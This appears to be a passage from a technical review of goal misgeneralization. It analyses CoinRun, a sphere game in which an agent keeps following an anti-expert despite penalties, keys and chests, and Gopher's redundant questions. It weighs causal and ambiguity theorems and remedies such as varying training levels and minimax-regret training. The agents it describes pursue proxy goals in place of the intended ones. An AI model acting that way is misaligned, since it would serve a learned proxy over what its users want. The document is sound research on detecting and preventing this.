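The anti-expert needs the hidden order as much as the expert does, because it has to know which spheres to avoid, so the arrow from $E$ to $P$ stays and only its rule changes. If the spheres are numbered 1 to 5 in the hidden order, the expert goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and back to 1. By the game's rules, the only full tour that never earns a point after the first sphere is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4 and back to 1, in either direction. This tour uses the five links that the correct order leaves out. Anyone who knew what the anti-expert was could watch one round and work out the correct order from the five links it never used, without making a mistake.

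So the anti-expert's path is as informative as the expert's. The hidden order still confounds the path with the rewarded spheres, as it did in training, but the correlation is now negative and equally strong. An agent can sensibly ignore a random bot, but ignoring an anti-expert would discard useful information.

The next table gives the score of an imaginary agent that follows each partner perfectly for 20 visits. Twenty visits is realistic, since Bhoopchand and colleagues report an expert bot averaging 23.5 points in one representative five-sphere game. The random bot in the table picks any of the other four spheres each time. Two of those four give a reward after a mistake, but only one does after a correct visit, so about 40% of the bot's visits are rewarded in the long run.

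| Partner | Arrow from hidden order to path | What the path reveals | Follower's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Present | The correct order | 20 |
| Random bot | Cut | Nothing | About −3 |
| Anti-expert | Present, with a new rule | The correct order, by elimination | −18 |

Shah and colleagues ran their comparison with 100 random seeds. They give the scores in a chart and describe the extremes in words. With the expert, the agent does about as well as the expert itself. With the anti-expert, it keeps following and does far worse than a random policy. For comparison, an agent that does nothing, or moves at random, usually scores 0 or 1. (A random policy is different from following a random bot, which moves purposefully from sphere to sphere and so runs up penalties.)

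Another intervention is to remove the partner, which blocks the arrow from $P$ to $A$ and leaves the agent to work out the order for itself. Bhoopchand and colleagues show an episode in which the agent has no partner and can't solve the task.

They also tried a milder change, adding noise to the expert's movements. The noisy path still depends on the hidden order. The agent could learn and remember the path until the noise exceeded 30%, and it still did well by following the expert at 50%, although it had never met a noisy expert in training. Coping with noise is weak evidence that the agent would cope with an expert who is consistently wrong.

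### Penalties the agent could read

Unlike the CoinRun agent, this one sees the reward from its previous step at every step. Its weights are frozen at test time, but its memory changes during the episode, so it could in principle change its behaviour without further training. On their video page, Shah and colleagues say it is "straightforward in principle" for the agent to realise that it is visiting the wrong spheres.

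The agent could find the right order from there with few penalties. Five spheres have ten possible links between them, and the hidden order uses five. As long as the agent never doubles back, each penalty exposes one of the five bad links, so a careful experimenter would incur at most five penalties. Over 20 visits, it would score at least 10 without help.

The agent failed when left alone, so perhaps it couldn't experiment. If so, its behaviour with the anti-expert looks more like a capability failure. Bhoopchand and colleagues plot four episodes that help to settle this, with one 1,800-step episode per row.

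| First half | Second half | What the agent does in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| No bot | No bot | Fails to solve the task |
| Bot follows a correct path | Bot is gone | Continues on the correct path |
| Bot follows a correct path | Bot follows a wrong path | Follows the bot |
| Bot follows a wrong path | Bot is gone | Repeats the wrong path |

The second and third rows begin in the same way. In the second, the agent has evidently remembered a correct path well enough to continue without help. In the third, it has had the same chance to learn the path but abandons it as soon as the bot goes wrong. This fits the definition by Shah and colleagues unusually well, because the agent could do the task without tuning or experimenting, just by continuing what it had been doing. One plotted episode per condition is weak evidence, though, and the main support for the general pattern is the 100-seed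 comparison.

An agent could also stand still, which requires no skill. It would score about 0, more than it would score by following an anti-expert all episode.

Bhoopchand and colleagues found a unit in the agent's memory, which they call a *goal neuron*, whose activity jumps whenever the agent enters a sphere. When the agent was alone, the jump was smaller if the sphere brought a penalty or if the agent had re-entered the same sphere. With the bot present, penalties no longer made the jump smaller. This suggests that information about penalties and repeat visits does reach the memory, but that the partner's presence overrides it. However, the evidence comes from one unit in a few episodes, and they didn't test whether altering its activity would change the agent's behavior.

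### How much doubt would have been enough?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a partner is either good (an expert) or bad (an anti-expert). A follower of a good partner still blunders into a wrong sphere on 5% of its visits, through clumsiness. A follower of a bad partner gets a penalty on 95% of them. Each penalty is then 19 times as likely with a bad partner as with a good one. If $q$ is the probability the agent gives to "bad" before the episode, its odds after $k$ penalties in a row are

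$$\frac{\Pr(\text{bad} \mid k)}{\Pr(\text{good} \mid k)} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times 19^k$$

Following a good partner earns an average of 0.9 points per visit, while following a bad one loses 0.9. Following stops being worthwhile once the partner is more likely to be bad than good.

| Prior doubt $q$ | After 1 penalty | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 78% | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
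| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.5% | 41% | 93% | Over 99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.7% | 12% | 71% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that thought one partner in a hundred was bad would stop following after two penalties. If it thought only one in a million was bad, it would stop after five, about a quarter of the way through a 20-visit episode. The more trusting agent would take longer to detect a random bot, about a dozen visits, because some of the bot's visits earn a reward.

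The last row is the exception. An agent with no doubt at all attributes every penalty to its own clumsiness, however many there are, and tries to follow more closely. Training gave this agent nothing to base a doubt on. Bhoopchand and colleagues acknowledge that it met only near-perfect experts, and they call its copying of bad demonstrations unsurprising for that reason. (They propose training with a wider range of partners.)

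They also suggest that training can build something close to the best possible Bayesian strategy into a network's weights. If so, it would be the best strategy for the training games, in which every partner was good, and the last row describes what it would do. But the trained network may not be calculating anything like these odds. A competent agent following an expert would almost never get ten penalties in a row, so training would have done almost nothing to shape what the agent does after them. The zero prior makes it unsurprising that the agent kept following, but the agent could have stopped or wandered off instead.

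### The partner also stopped disappearing

Besides changing the partner for the test, Shah and colleagues kept it visible throughout. In training, the expert had a small probability of switching between visible and hidden at each step. In the later stages of training, this probability ranged from 2 in 1,800 to 40 in 1,800, or an average of 2 to 40 switches per 1,800-step episode.

A partner that is always present gives the agent more time to follow it, which raises the score with an expert and lowers it with an anti-expert. The agent is also never alone, when it might have fallen back on some other behavior. The partner's constant presence could explain part of the very low score with the anti-expert.

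The bot's constant presence probably doesn't explain the failure itself. Unbroken company wasn't entirely new to the agent. At the lowest switching rate, about one training episode in seven had no switch, and Bhoopchand and colleagues regularly ran check episodes during training in which the expert never left. In the last of the four plotted episodes, the bot did disappear, and the agent kept repeating the wrong path by itself. The expert in the comparison by Shah and colleagues never left either, so the contrast between expert and anti-expert is fair. The missing disappearances do make comparisons between test scores and training scores unreliable.

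### What else pushed the agent towards its partner

The reward was correct, but an additional training target, the attention loss, also shaped the network. Part of the network had to use the agent's memory and current action to predict where the expert partner was relative to the agent, and training penalised errors in the prediction. The loss had ten times the weight of the main learning objective and was switched off whenever the expert was hidden.

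As described, this loss scores a prediction of the partner's position and adds nothing to the reward, so an agent far from the partner could satisfy it perfectly by predicting that position correctly. If the loss had rewarded the agent for staying near the partner, following would have been partly what the designers asked for, and the case would be a poor example of goal misgeneralization. The loss affects what the network represents. In the graph of training, it has an arrow into the mechanism node for the policy, and it makes a dependence of $A$ on $P$ much easier to learn.

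Without the attention loss, the agent treated the expert bot as background noise and scored 0. An agent trained with no expert at all also scored 0 and learned to stay away from the spheres. In worlds of this difficulty, agents apparently could not learn a better goal than following the expert, even when the expert was removed from training.

The choice of training worlds pushed in the same direction. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much the agent gained from the expert with a *cultural transmission metric*:

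$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\rm full} - A_{\rm solo}}{E_{\rm score}} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{\rm half} - A_{\rm solo}}{E_{\rm score}}$$

$E_{\rm score}$ is the expert's score, and the other terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, for the first half only, and not at all. An agent that only follows the expert gets 0.75, because it matches the expert's score when the expert stays, gets half that score when the expert leaves halfway, and gets nothing alone. An agent that also remembers the path perfectly gets 1. An agent that needs no help gets about 0, however well it plays.

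The first experiment used only one easy kind of world, small and flat with four spheres. The agent learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route, and finally to do without it. It tested possible orders, used the results to find the right one, and then visited the spheres more efficiently than the expert. Its cultural transmission metric fell back towards 0 while its score kept rising. This is the intended behaviour, or close to it, and it shows that an agent of this design can learn to use its rewards in the way that would expose an anti-expert.

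For MEDAL-ADR, Bhoopchand and colleagues deliberately prevented that last stage. They made the worlds harder when the metric rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, so that learning from the expert would always remain more rewarding than independence. They had a good reason, since they wanted to study cultural transmission. Still, this choice qualifies the claims that nobody designed or coaxed the failure. They didn't intend to produce an agent that would follow a bad partner, but they did set up the training so that the agent would keep following, and an agent that stopped would probably have learned to act on penalties.

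### The same path with two different orders

A cleaner test would keep the disappearances as they were in training and change only the partner's rule. A smaller difference would remain, because the expert and the anti-expert take different routes. A route that crosses itself more often tends to be longer, so the two partners may reach different numbers of spheres in the same time.

With five spheres, an experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the partner's movements the same and changing the hidden order. The experimenter records one tour of the spheres and replays it in two games with the same terrain, starting positions and disappearances. In the first game, the hidden order is the recorded tour. In the second, it consists of the five links that the tour never uses. The partner is then an expert in the first game and an anti-expert in the second, while making exactly the same movements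 in both. Bhoopchand and colleagues already replay recorded human paths as partners in some of their evaluations, so the environment evidently supports this.

The agent would sense exactly the same things in both games until it entered its second sphere, when it would gain a point in one game and lose a point in the other. If its behaviour after that differed systematically, over enough runs to average out the randomness in its actions, the reward would have to be the cause. If its behaviour didn't differ while the partner was visible, the arrow from $R$ to the next $A$ would be missing in those conditions, even though the network receives the reward at every step. If the agent hesitated or strayed a little more often in the game with the penalty, it would be using its penalties, but too weakly to stop following the partner.

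The attention loss is harder to hold fixed because it affected the agent during training, before the test. To measure its contribution, someone would have to train several agents with different weights on that loss and run the same pair of games on each. Bhoopchand and colleagues varied the weight and found that higher values made the agent better at learning from the expert, but they tested this only with a partner who was right.

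## Whether the training data could have revealed the intended goal

The agent that followed a bad partner had trained only with good ones, and the CoinRun agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. Perhaps neither agent could have learned anything better, because its training never separated the intended goal from the proxy. Carey and colleagues argue this for CoinRun in their 2023 tutorial and go further, concluding that generalising from those levels was impossible.

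### An argument from causal discovery

Their mechanism graph looks like this, with the arrows reconstructed from what its nodes stand for.

```
distribution of          coin
coin positions    ──→    position
      │
      ↓
   policy   ←──   reward function
```

During training, the distribution and the reward function both shape the policy. At test, the researchers change the distribution but the policy stays as it was, and it fails. Carey and colleagues explain the failure in four steps:

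1. The coin's position didn't vary in training, so the distribution is *unfaithful*, meaning that it contains a causal link without any statistical dependence.
2. *Causal discovery*, the task of working out a causal graph from data, can't recover the graph from such a distribution.
3. An agent that does nearly as well as possible under every shift in its environment must have learned the environment's causal graph.
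4. So no agent could have learned to generalise from those levels.

Many causal discovery methods assume faithfulness, which means they treat two variables that look independent in the data as having no causal link. A lamp switch that nobody touches violates this assumption, because the switch controls the lamp but records of the room would show no relationship between the two.

The first step needs a small correction for CoinRun, because the coin's column varies from level to level and only the gap between the coin and the end of the level is constant. The reward therefore depends statistically on the coin's column, as two invented levels show.

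| End of level $P$ | Coin $G$ | Character stops at | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| 50 | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 |
| 70 | 70 | 50 | 0 |

Stopping at column 50 earns 10 in the first level and nothing in the second, so something about the level must matter. It could be the coin or the end. Once we know where the level ends and where the character goes, the coin's column adds nothing to our prediction of the reward:

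$$R \perp G \mid P, A$$

But the true graph has an arrow from $G$ to $R$, so this independence violates faithfulness. A false graph that replaces this arrow with one from $P$ to $R$ fits the same data. With this correction, the first step holds.

The second step relies on a result about learners that only observe. A reinforcement learning agent also acts, and intervening is usually the best way to settle a causal question. But the CoinRun agent controls only its own route and can't move the coin. Even if it tried stopping at every column of every training level and learned exactly which ones give reward, the results would fit both graphs.

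There may be a small exception. A character that arrives in mid-jump could spend a few frames in the last column, above the coin, before it lands and gets the reward. A very careful learner could infer from those frames that reaching the column isn't itself rewarded. But because the character gets the coin almost immediately afterward, those frames would have very little effect on which goal training favors.

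### What an adaptable agent must know

The theorem behind the third step had not yet been published when Carey and colleagues gave the tutorial. Richens and Everitt (2024) published the proof in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe a task as a *causal influence diagram*, a causal graph with one node for the agent's decision $D$ and another for its utility $U$, the quantity the agent should maximise. The remaining variables describe the environment.

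The shifts they consider are *local interventions*, which apply a fixed function to one variable regardless of the others. Setting a variable to a constant is one example, and moving every coin five columns to the left is another. A mixture applies each of several local interventions with some probability. Write $\pi_\sigma$ for the agent's policy under shift $\sigma$ and $\pi^*_\sigma$ for the best possible policy under that shift. The agent is robust if, for every mixture,

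$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the most that the agent may fall short. The theorem states that, for almost all tasks meeting two conditions, anyone who knows all these policies can work out an approximate causal model of everything that affects the utility. When $\delta$ is small, the model's errors are at most proportional to it, though the model may omit weak links. When $\delta$ is zero, the model is exact. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies that fall only slightly short.

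The proof works by finding the point at which a shift changes the agent's decision. Suppose an agent earns a point for correctly guessing which half of a closed box contains some cheese, and the cheese is in the right half with probability 0.9. The agent bets on the right half. Someone then announces that they will move the cheese to the left half with probability $p$ and otherwise leave it alone. The cheese is now in the right half with probability $0.9(1-p)$, so the agent should switch its bet once $p$ exceeds 4/9. An outsider who knows only that the agent switches at 4/9 can recover the original probability by calculating $0.5 / (1 - 4/9) = 0.9$. To find out whether a lamp above the box affects where the cheese is, the outsider can repeat the procedure with the lamp forced on and then forced off, and compare the switching points.

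"Almost all" excludes finely tuned cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the utility but not its average. Such a variable never affects which decision is best, so it can't be detected from the agent's policies. A generator that puts the coin at the end with probability exactly 1 is also a very special setting, so the theorem may not cover it.

### How far the theorem applies to CoinRun

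The first condition is that the agent's decision must not affect anything in the environment that the utility depends on. A classifier meets this condition because its label doesn't change the photograph, but a CoinRun agent violates it because each move changes the character's position, which determines whether it gets the coin. Richens and Everitt expected that the proof could be extended to such tasks. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since proved a version for them in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes this result as a partial generalisation. The limitation therefore seems less serious than it did in 2023.

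The second condition is that no single policy is best under every distribution. CoinRun fails this condition too if the coin is always in view, because "go to the coin" is then the best policy wherever the coin is. An agent with that policy wouldn't need to know how the generator places coins, or to change its policy if the placement rule changed. The condition holds when the coin is off the screen, since the best place to look then depends on where coins usually are.

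The theorem also takes the utility function as given, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out. It concerns what an agent must know about its environment to maximise a particular utility. The CoinRun agent knew enough about its environment to dodge monsters and reach the end of the level. Its training left open whether the coin or the end of the level produced the reward, which is a question about the utility function. The unfaithful arrow leads into $R$, so it is in the part of the diagram that the theorem assumes rather than recovers.

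The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has taken place, but the CoinRun agent wasn't told that the coin had moved. This difference matters less. Richens and Everitt argue that adapting to an unannounced shift is harder than adapting to a known one, so an agent that can do it must know at least as much.

Even without these problems, "impossible" would be too strong. The theorem applies to agents that cope with every mixture of local interventions, but the CoinRun test involved only one kind of shift. Strictly, that shift wasn't local, because the layout determines which places for a coin are accessible. An agent might lack most of the causal graph and still cope with it. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned only part of the graph.

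An agent could also generalise by luck. Suppose that two networks train on the same levels from different random starts, and one learns to go right while the other learns to seek the coin. The second generalises to moved coins although its data never favoured that policy over the other. This is consistent with the theorem, under which any policy that contains the same information as the causal model counts as having learned the model, however training produced that policy. In the slides for their 2024 conference talk, Richens and Everitt still state without qualification that an agent can't generalise if it can't learn the causal model. It would be safer to say that no training method can guarantee generalisation from such data alone. We can't predict from the argument that a given agent will fail, or which goal it will pursue if it does.

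### Information from outside the training levels

The qualification "from such data alone" matters because a person who had played other video games would probably guess that the coin was the point of the level. Richens and Everitt leave room for this kind of knowledge. In their example of a classifier, the joint distribution of labels and features can't show which causes which unless the process that generated the data meets some further assumption, which prior knowledge can supply.

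Unlabelled examples from the new setting can also help. If someone shifts the labels and the distribution of features also changes, the labels must affect the features. Armstrong and colleagues used similar data for CoinRun. Their coin-seeking agent kept learning on levels where the coin had been moved, but it received no reward information there. Those levels showed that the coin and the end of the level could be in different places, but not which one was rewarded. After their algorithm had found two candidate reward functions, a person supplied the missing information with a single choice between them.

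### When two goals tie

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* avoids the theorem's assumption of a known utility by comparing two utilities directly. Let $S$ be the set of distributions that the agent trains on, $U$ the training objective and $\tilde U$ some other objective. Training is *ambiguous* between them if they have the same optimal policies on every training distribution:

$$\arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[U] = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}^\pi_\sigma[\tilde U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma \in S$$

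The other objective is *substantially divergent* if, on some distribution, every policy that maximises $\tilde U$ does very badly by $U$. When both conditions hold, a training method that could produce any agent that is optimal on $S$ may produce one that pursues $\tilde U$ elsewhere. The proof is that an agent that will later pursue $\tilde U$ is also optimal on $S$, so it is one of the agents the method could produce. This shows only that the outcome is possible, without giving its probability.

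Exact ties are rare in practice, and training seldom finds an exactly optimal policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* allows for both facts. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the true goal $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the proxy. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal:

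$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best true reward by more than $C$. In a proxy-distinguishing shift, the share of C-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in the training distribution to $\beta$ in the deployment distribution, and all other levels are non-distinguishing.

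Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops at some policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Consider a policy that is optimal for the proxy in every level and loses more than $C$ in each distinguishing level. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may stop at this policy. In deployment, its average loss exceeds $\beta C$. For example, with $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, a policy could have an average loss of at most 0.001 in training but more than 0.45 in deployment.

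Besides tolerating different amounts of error, the two definitions set conditions of different strength. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires the two sets of optimal policies to be identical, while *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* requires only that pursuing the proxy is always right, even if other policies would be just as good. The weaker condition is enough to allow goal misgeneralization, because training then does not discourage pursuing the proxy.

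### The four cases compared

CoinRun nearly meets both definitions. Apart from details such as a few frames in mid-jump, a policy that reaches the end as fast as possible also gets the coin as fast as possible, so $\alpha$ is about zero. In the test, $\beta$ is the share of levels in which a character can run to the end without touching the coin.

The agent that followed its partner meets the weaker condition but arguably not the stricter one. Following a perfect expert, or repeating its path once it had gone, was always right in training, so $\alpha$ was again about zero. However, the reward was the same in either direction around the spheres, so a policy that already knew the order could have gone the opposite way from the expert and earned just as much. Some policies were therefore optimal for the intended goal but not for the proxy. Every episode with an anti-expert is distinguishing,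 so $\beta$ is 1 there.

In Tree Gridworld, the agent's reward always made it clear that chopping trees was rewarded, but its early experience didn't show how slowly trees grow back when few remain. The missing information was therefore about the environment, which makes this case closer than CoinRun to the one that Richens and Everitt analyse. However, because chopping affects the number of trees, it needs Ceriscioli and Mohan's version of the analysis. The agent could also produce the missing data itself by cutting down nearly all the trees, and it eventually did.

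In keys and chests, the training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy much more strongly. If the proxy is only to collect keys, an agent that picks up every key and then stands still is optimal for that proxy, but in training it opens only the chests it happens to walk over. Any reasonable method should therefore reject this policy.

A milder proxy gives one point for each key and one for each opened chest. In the example from the earlier section, every object lies ten steps from every other and the discount factor is 0.999. The order in which the agent collects keys and opens chests therefore doesn't affect its return under this proxy, as long as it wastes no steps, so fetching all the keys first is one of the optimal policies.

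| Level | Best discounted reward | All keys first | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 4 keys and 8 chests | 3.81 | 3.75 | 1.5% |
| Test, 8 keys and 4 chests | 3.81 | 3.60 | 5.4% |

Training could easily miss a loss of 1.5%, but the same proxy's loss at test, 5.4%, is also small unless the agent runs out of time. The other proxy would lead to a large loss at test, but it would have done so in training too. So neither proxy does as well as the intended goal in training and then drastically worse at test.

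In keys and chests, the training rewards also showed, thousands of times, that opening a chest earned a point and picking up a key earned nothing. A learner that tried to infer the reward function from this data would have concluded that only opening chests is rewarded. It could then have worked out that a surplus key is useless, even if it had never seen one. In CoinRun, the same learner could not have told whether the reward was for getting the coin or for reaching the end of the level.

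The trained agent evidently did not make that inference. Training had adjusted its policy to levels with plenty of chests, where it never needed to stop collecting keys. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent could earn a high reward on those levels by concentrating on keys. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about Monster Gridworld. Training there provided the information needed to tell the goals apart, because the agent got points for apples and never for shields. But an agent pursuing the misgeneralized goal still scored well in training, and Shah and colleagues consider that enough for the failure to be possible.

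Training can leave the intended goal open in two ways. The data may fit two different reward functions, as in CoinRun. Or the data may identify the reward function, but training doesn't require the policy to follow it in unfamiliar situations, as in keys and chests. Better inference from the same data could help only in the second case.

### What decides between goals that both fit

If several policies do well in training, something other than the reward determines which one an agent learns. Shah and colleagues attribute the outcome to random effects, such as the network's starting weights, and to *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a network and its training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

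Two such biases came up in the earlier cases, one towards simple goals and one towards goals with more frequent feedback. No one has tested either bias on those agents by varying only the simplicity of the goal or the frequency of feedback. Frequency also can't explain much when the features that define the two candidate goals always occur together, as the colour and shape of a single object do.

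Training history is the influence with the best evidence. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* reports on agents that trained in small mazes, each containing an object of one colour and one shape. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. With three colours and four shapes, there were twelve possible objects. Twelve agents trained on one object each. The experimenters then made eight copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second object, which was red or black. This made 108 agents, including the original twelve.

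As in the maze with the yellow line, the data in a single training stage don't show whether the goal is the target's colour or its shape. To test the agent, the experimenters put two objects in each maze and counted which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, some of which had a new colour or one of two new shapes.

The agents could have behaved erratically in these mazes, since training had never asked them to choose. Instead, a single score for each object described their choices fairly well. If objects $a$ and $b$ have scores $s_a$ and $s_b$, the model predicts

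$$\Pr(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_a - s_b)}}$$

The agent picks $a$ 73% of the time when $a$ leads by one point, and 88% of the time when it leads by two. The experimenters fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict the more popular object in each remaining pair. They were right for 89.7% of those pairs. This supports describing these agents as having goals, even where the reward had not specified one.

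Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and the cross was the most influential shape. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour mattered more in their test with a yellow gem and a red line. The two studies used different games, networks and drawings, so probably neither colour nor shape is favoured in general. Ramanauskas and Şimşek had already found that details such as an image's colour channels can determine which one an agent follows.

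Agents trained on one object and then on a second still valued features of the first that the second lacked. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new feature much less than it otherwise would have. For instance, an agent trained to pursue a red cross can find a red diamond by its colour, so it learns little about the diamond shape. Reversing the order of the two stages could substantially change the agent's final preferences.

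Two agents can finish training in the same environment, with the same reward and the same causal graph, and still pursue different goals because of what they learned earlier. A graph of the final environment can't show this. It would need another mechanism node for the earlier environment, with an arrow into the policy.

The experimenters also tried to predict the preferences from the training history. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, represents an agent's preferences with a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training would change those numbers to increase reward. It predicted behaviour accurately, including for types of training history that they had not used to fit it. The ambiguity conditions don't provide such predictions. But the experimenters had built every object in these mazes from a short list of colours and shapes, so they knew in advance which features might matter.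 Nobody had such a list for CoinRun, where an additional experiment was needed even to distinguish going to the wall from going right.

### "What's 6?"

Goal misgeneralization can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues about arithmetic. In each, a user asks the model to evaluate an expression such as $x + y - 3$, and the model asks for the value of each unknown before it answers. These examples serve as the training data, and Gopher's weights don't change.

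All ten examples had exactly two unknowns. Several rules fit these examples equally well but differ in how many questions the model should ask when an expression has more or fewer unknowns.

| Unknowns in the expression | One question per unknown | One per unknown, but at least one | Always two questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (every example) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

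Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, which is evidence against the goal of always asking two questions. When the expression had no unknowns, it asked redundant questions. Given $6 + 2$, it asked "What's 6?", and when the user replied that 6 was 6, it answered 8. Shah and colleagues describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Only expressions without unknowns distinguish this goal from the intended one.

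The examples in Gopher's prompt were ambiguous, but the instruction to give the value of the expression once all variables are known resolved the ambiguity, because it also covers an expression with no variables. Gopher's training text must also have contained the number 6 many times. Gopher therefore had the two kinds of outside information that could have resolved the ambiguity in CoinRun, a statement of the intended goal and plenty of prior knowledge, but it still followed the pattern in the examples. Gopher is several generations old, so this mistake is weak evidence of how current models would handle the same prompt.

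## Varying the suspected variable in training

Each diagram shows a variable that stayed fixed, or nearly fixed, during training. In CoinRun it is the distance between the coin and the end of the level, and in the sphere game it is the rule the partner follows. If a diagram identifies the right variable, varying it in training while keeping the reward correct should remove the failure, and varying other variables should not.

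The CoinRun results support the second prediction. The training levels varied in their platforms, pits and monsters, but the failure persisted in the replication even with almost 100 million levels. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing it requires a different kind of diversity.

### Moving some of the coins

To vary the coin's position, the CoinRun experiments trained a series of agents, each with a different share $\alpha$ of levels in which the generator placed the coin at random. The rule $G = P$ holds with probability $1-\alpha$, and otherwise the coin can be anywhere the character can reach. When 2% of training levels had random coins, the agent missed the coin and ran to the end of test levels far less often than when none did, and more random coins helped further. The usual training set has 100,000 levels, so 2% is only 2,000 levels.

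In their replication, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's horizontal position differently, drawing it at random from a stretch that finished at the end of the level. They trained agents with stretches of different lengths and tested each agent over 1,000 episodes. An agent trained with coins only in the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere in the level when tested.

The 2% is a share of levels, while the 20% is a distance. In the original runs, the coin was at the end in at least 98% of training levels but could be anywhere in the others. In the replication, it was placed short of the end in most training levels, but never by much.

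Agents in the maze needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better on mazes with the cheese anywhere, but they kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. This somewhat surprised the researchers, because the corner by then did not perfectly predict where the cheese was.

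The maze result is less surprising if the agent learned a mixture of the two goals, such as "go to the top right, then take any cheese nearby". That rule finds the cheese in every training maze when the cheese is kept in a small region near the corner, and fails when it is on the far side. A CoinRun agent could in principle learn a similar rule, "run to the last fifth of the level, then look for the coin". But it sees only the part of the level around its character, so a coin near the end looks much like a coin halfway along. The maze agent sees the whole maze and can always tell where the corner is. This difference would explain why a narrow spread of positions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. The published runs don't test this explanation, but repeating them with the maze agent shown only the squares around the mouse would.

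### What a wrong goal costs in training

The amount of variety needed should also depend on how much reward the agent loses by following the proxy. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner still averages 0.99, so learning to follow the cheese would raise its average reward by only 0.01.

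The loss is smaller still when the proxy sometimes succeeds by accident. A hand-written policy that kept moving right got 55.5% of randomly placed coins, so the calculation uses an assumed miss rate of 45% for "go right". In the invented level with 8 keys and 4 chests, fetching all the keys first reduced the reward by about 5%. The table gives the average loss over all training levels, as a share of the best possible reward. For keys and chests, it counts only the loss in the altered levels.

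| Share of altered levels | Corner instead of cheese | "Go right" instead of coin | All keys first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.045% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.45% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Training may well stop before it removes a loss of a fraction of a percent. On these numbers, over-collecting keys causes as much loss as going to the wrong corner only when twenty times as many levels are altered.

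The size of the loss can't be the whole explanation. With 2% random coins, a CoinRun agent stood to gain about 0.9% by following the coin, and it largely learned to do so. In a similar maze game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, agents stood to gain about 1% when the cheese was away from the corner in 1% of levels, but they still misgeneralized. The training settings may account for some of this difference. The CoinRun agent had a learning rate ten times as large and a bonus for varied actions that was also ten times as large. Varied actions make an agent standing at the wrong place more likely to wander back and find the reward.

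### Searching for levels with high regret

If distinguishing levels are rare, a designer who knows what they look like can simply add more. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* studies a way of finding them without that knowledge. It uses *regret*, the gap between the reward a policy $\pi$ gets on a level $\theta$ and the best that any policy could get there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

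Take a mouse that always goes to the corner, in three invented mazes.

| Maze | Best possible reward | Mouse's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the distinguishing maze has any regret, however rare that maze is. The third row shows why the method doesn't simply select levels with low reward. An adversary that did so might settle on mazes with unreachable cheese, from which the agent learns nothing.

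Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose regret is smallest on the worst mix $\Lambda$ that an adversary could choose:

$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

The agent in these games sees the entire level, so one policy can be optimal in every level. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every mix of levels, including the one the agent meets after training. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best *average* can have more regret than that after training.

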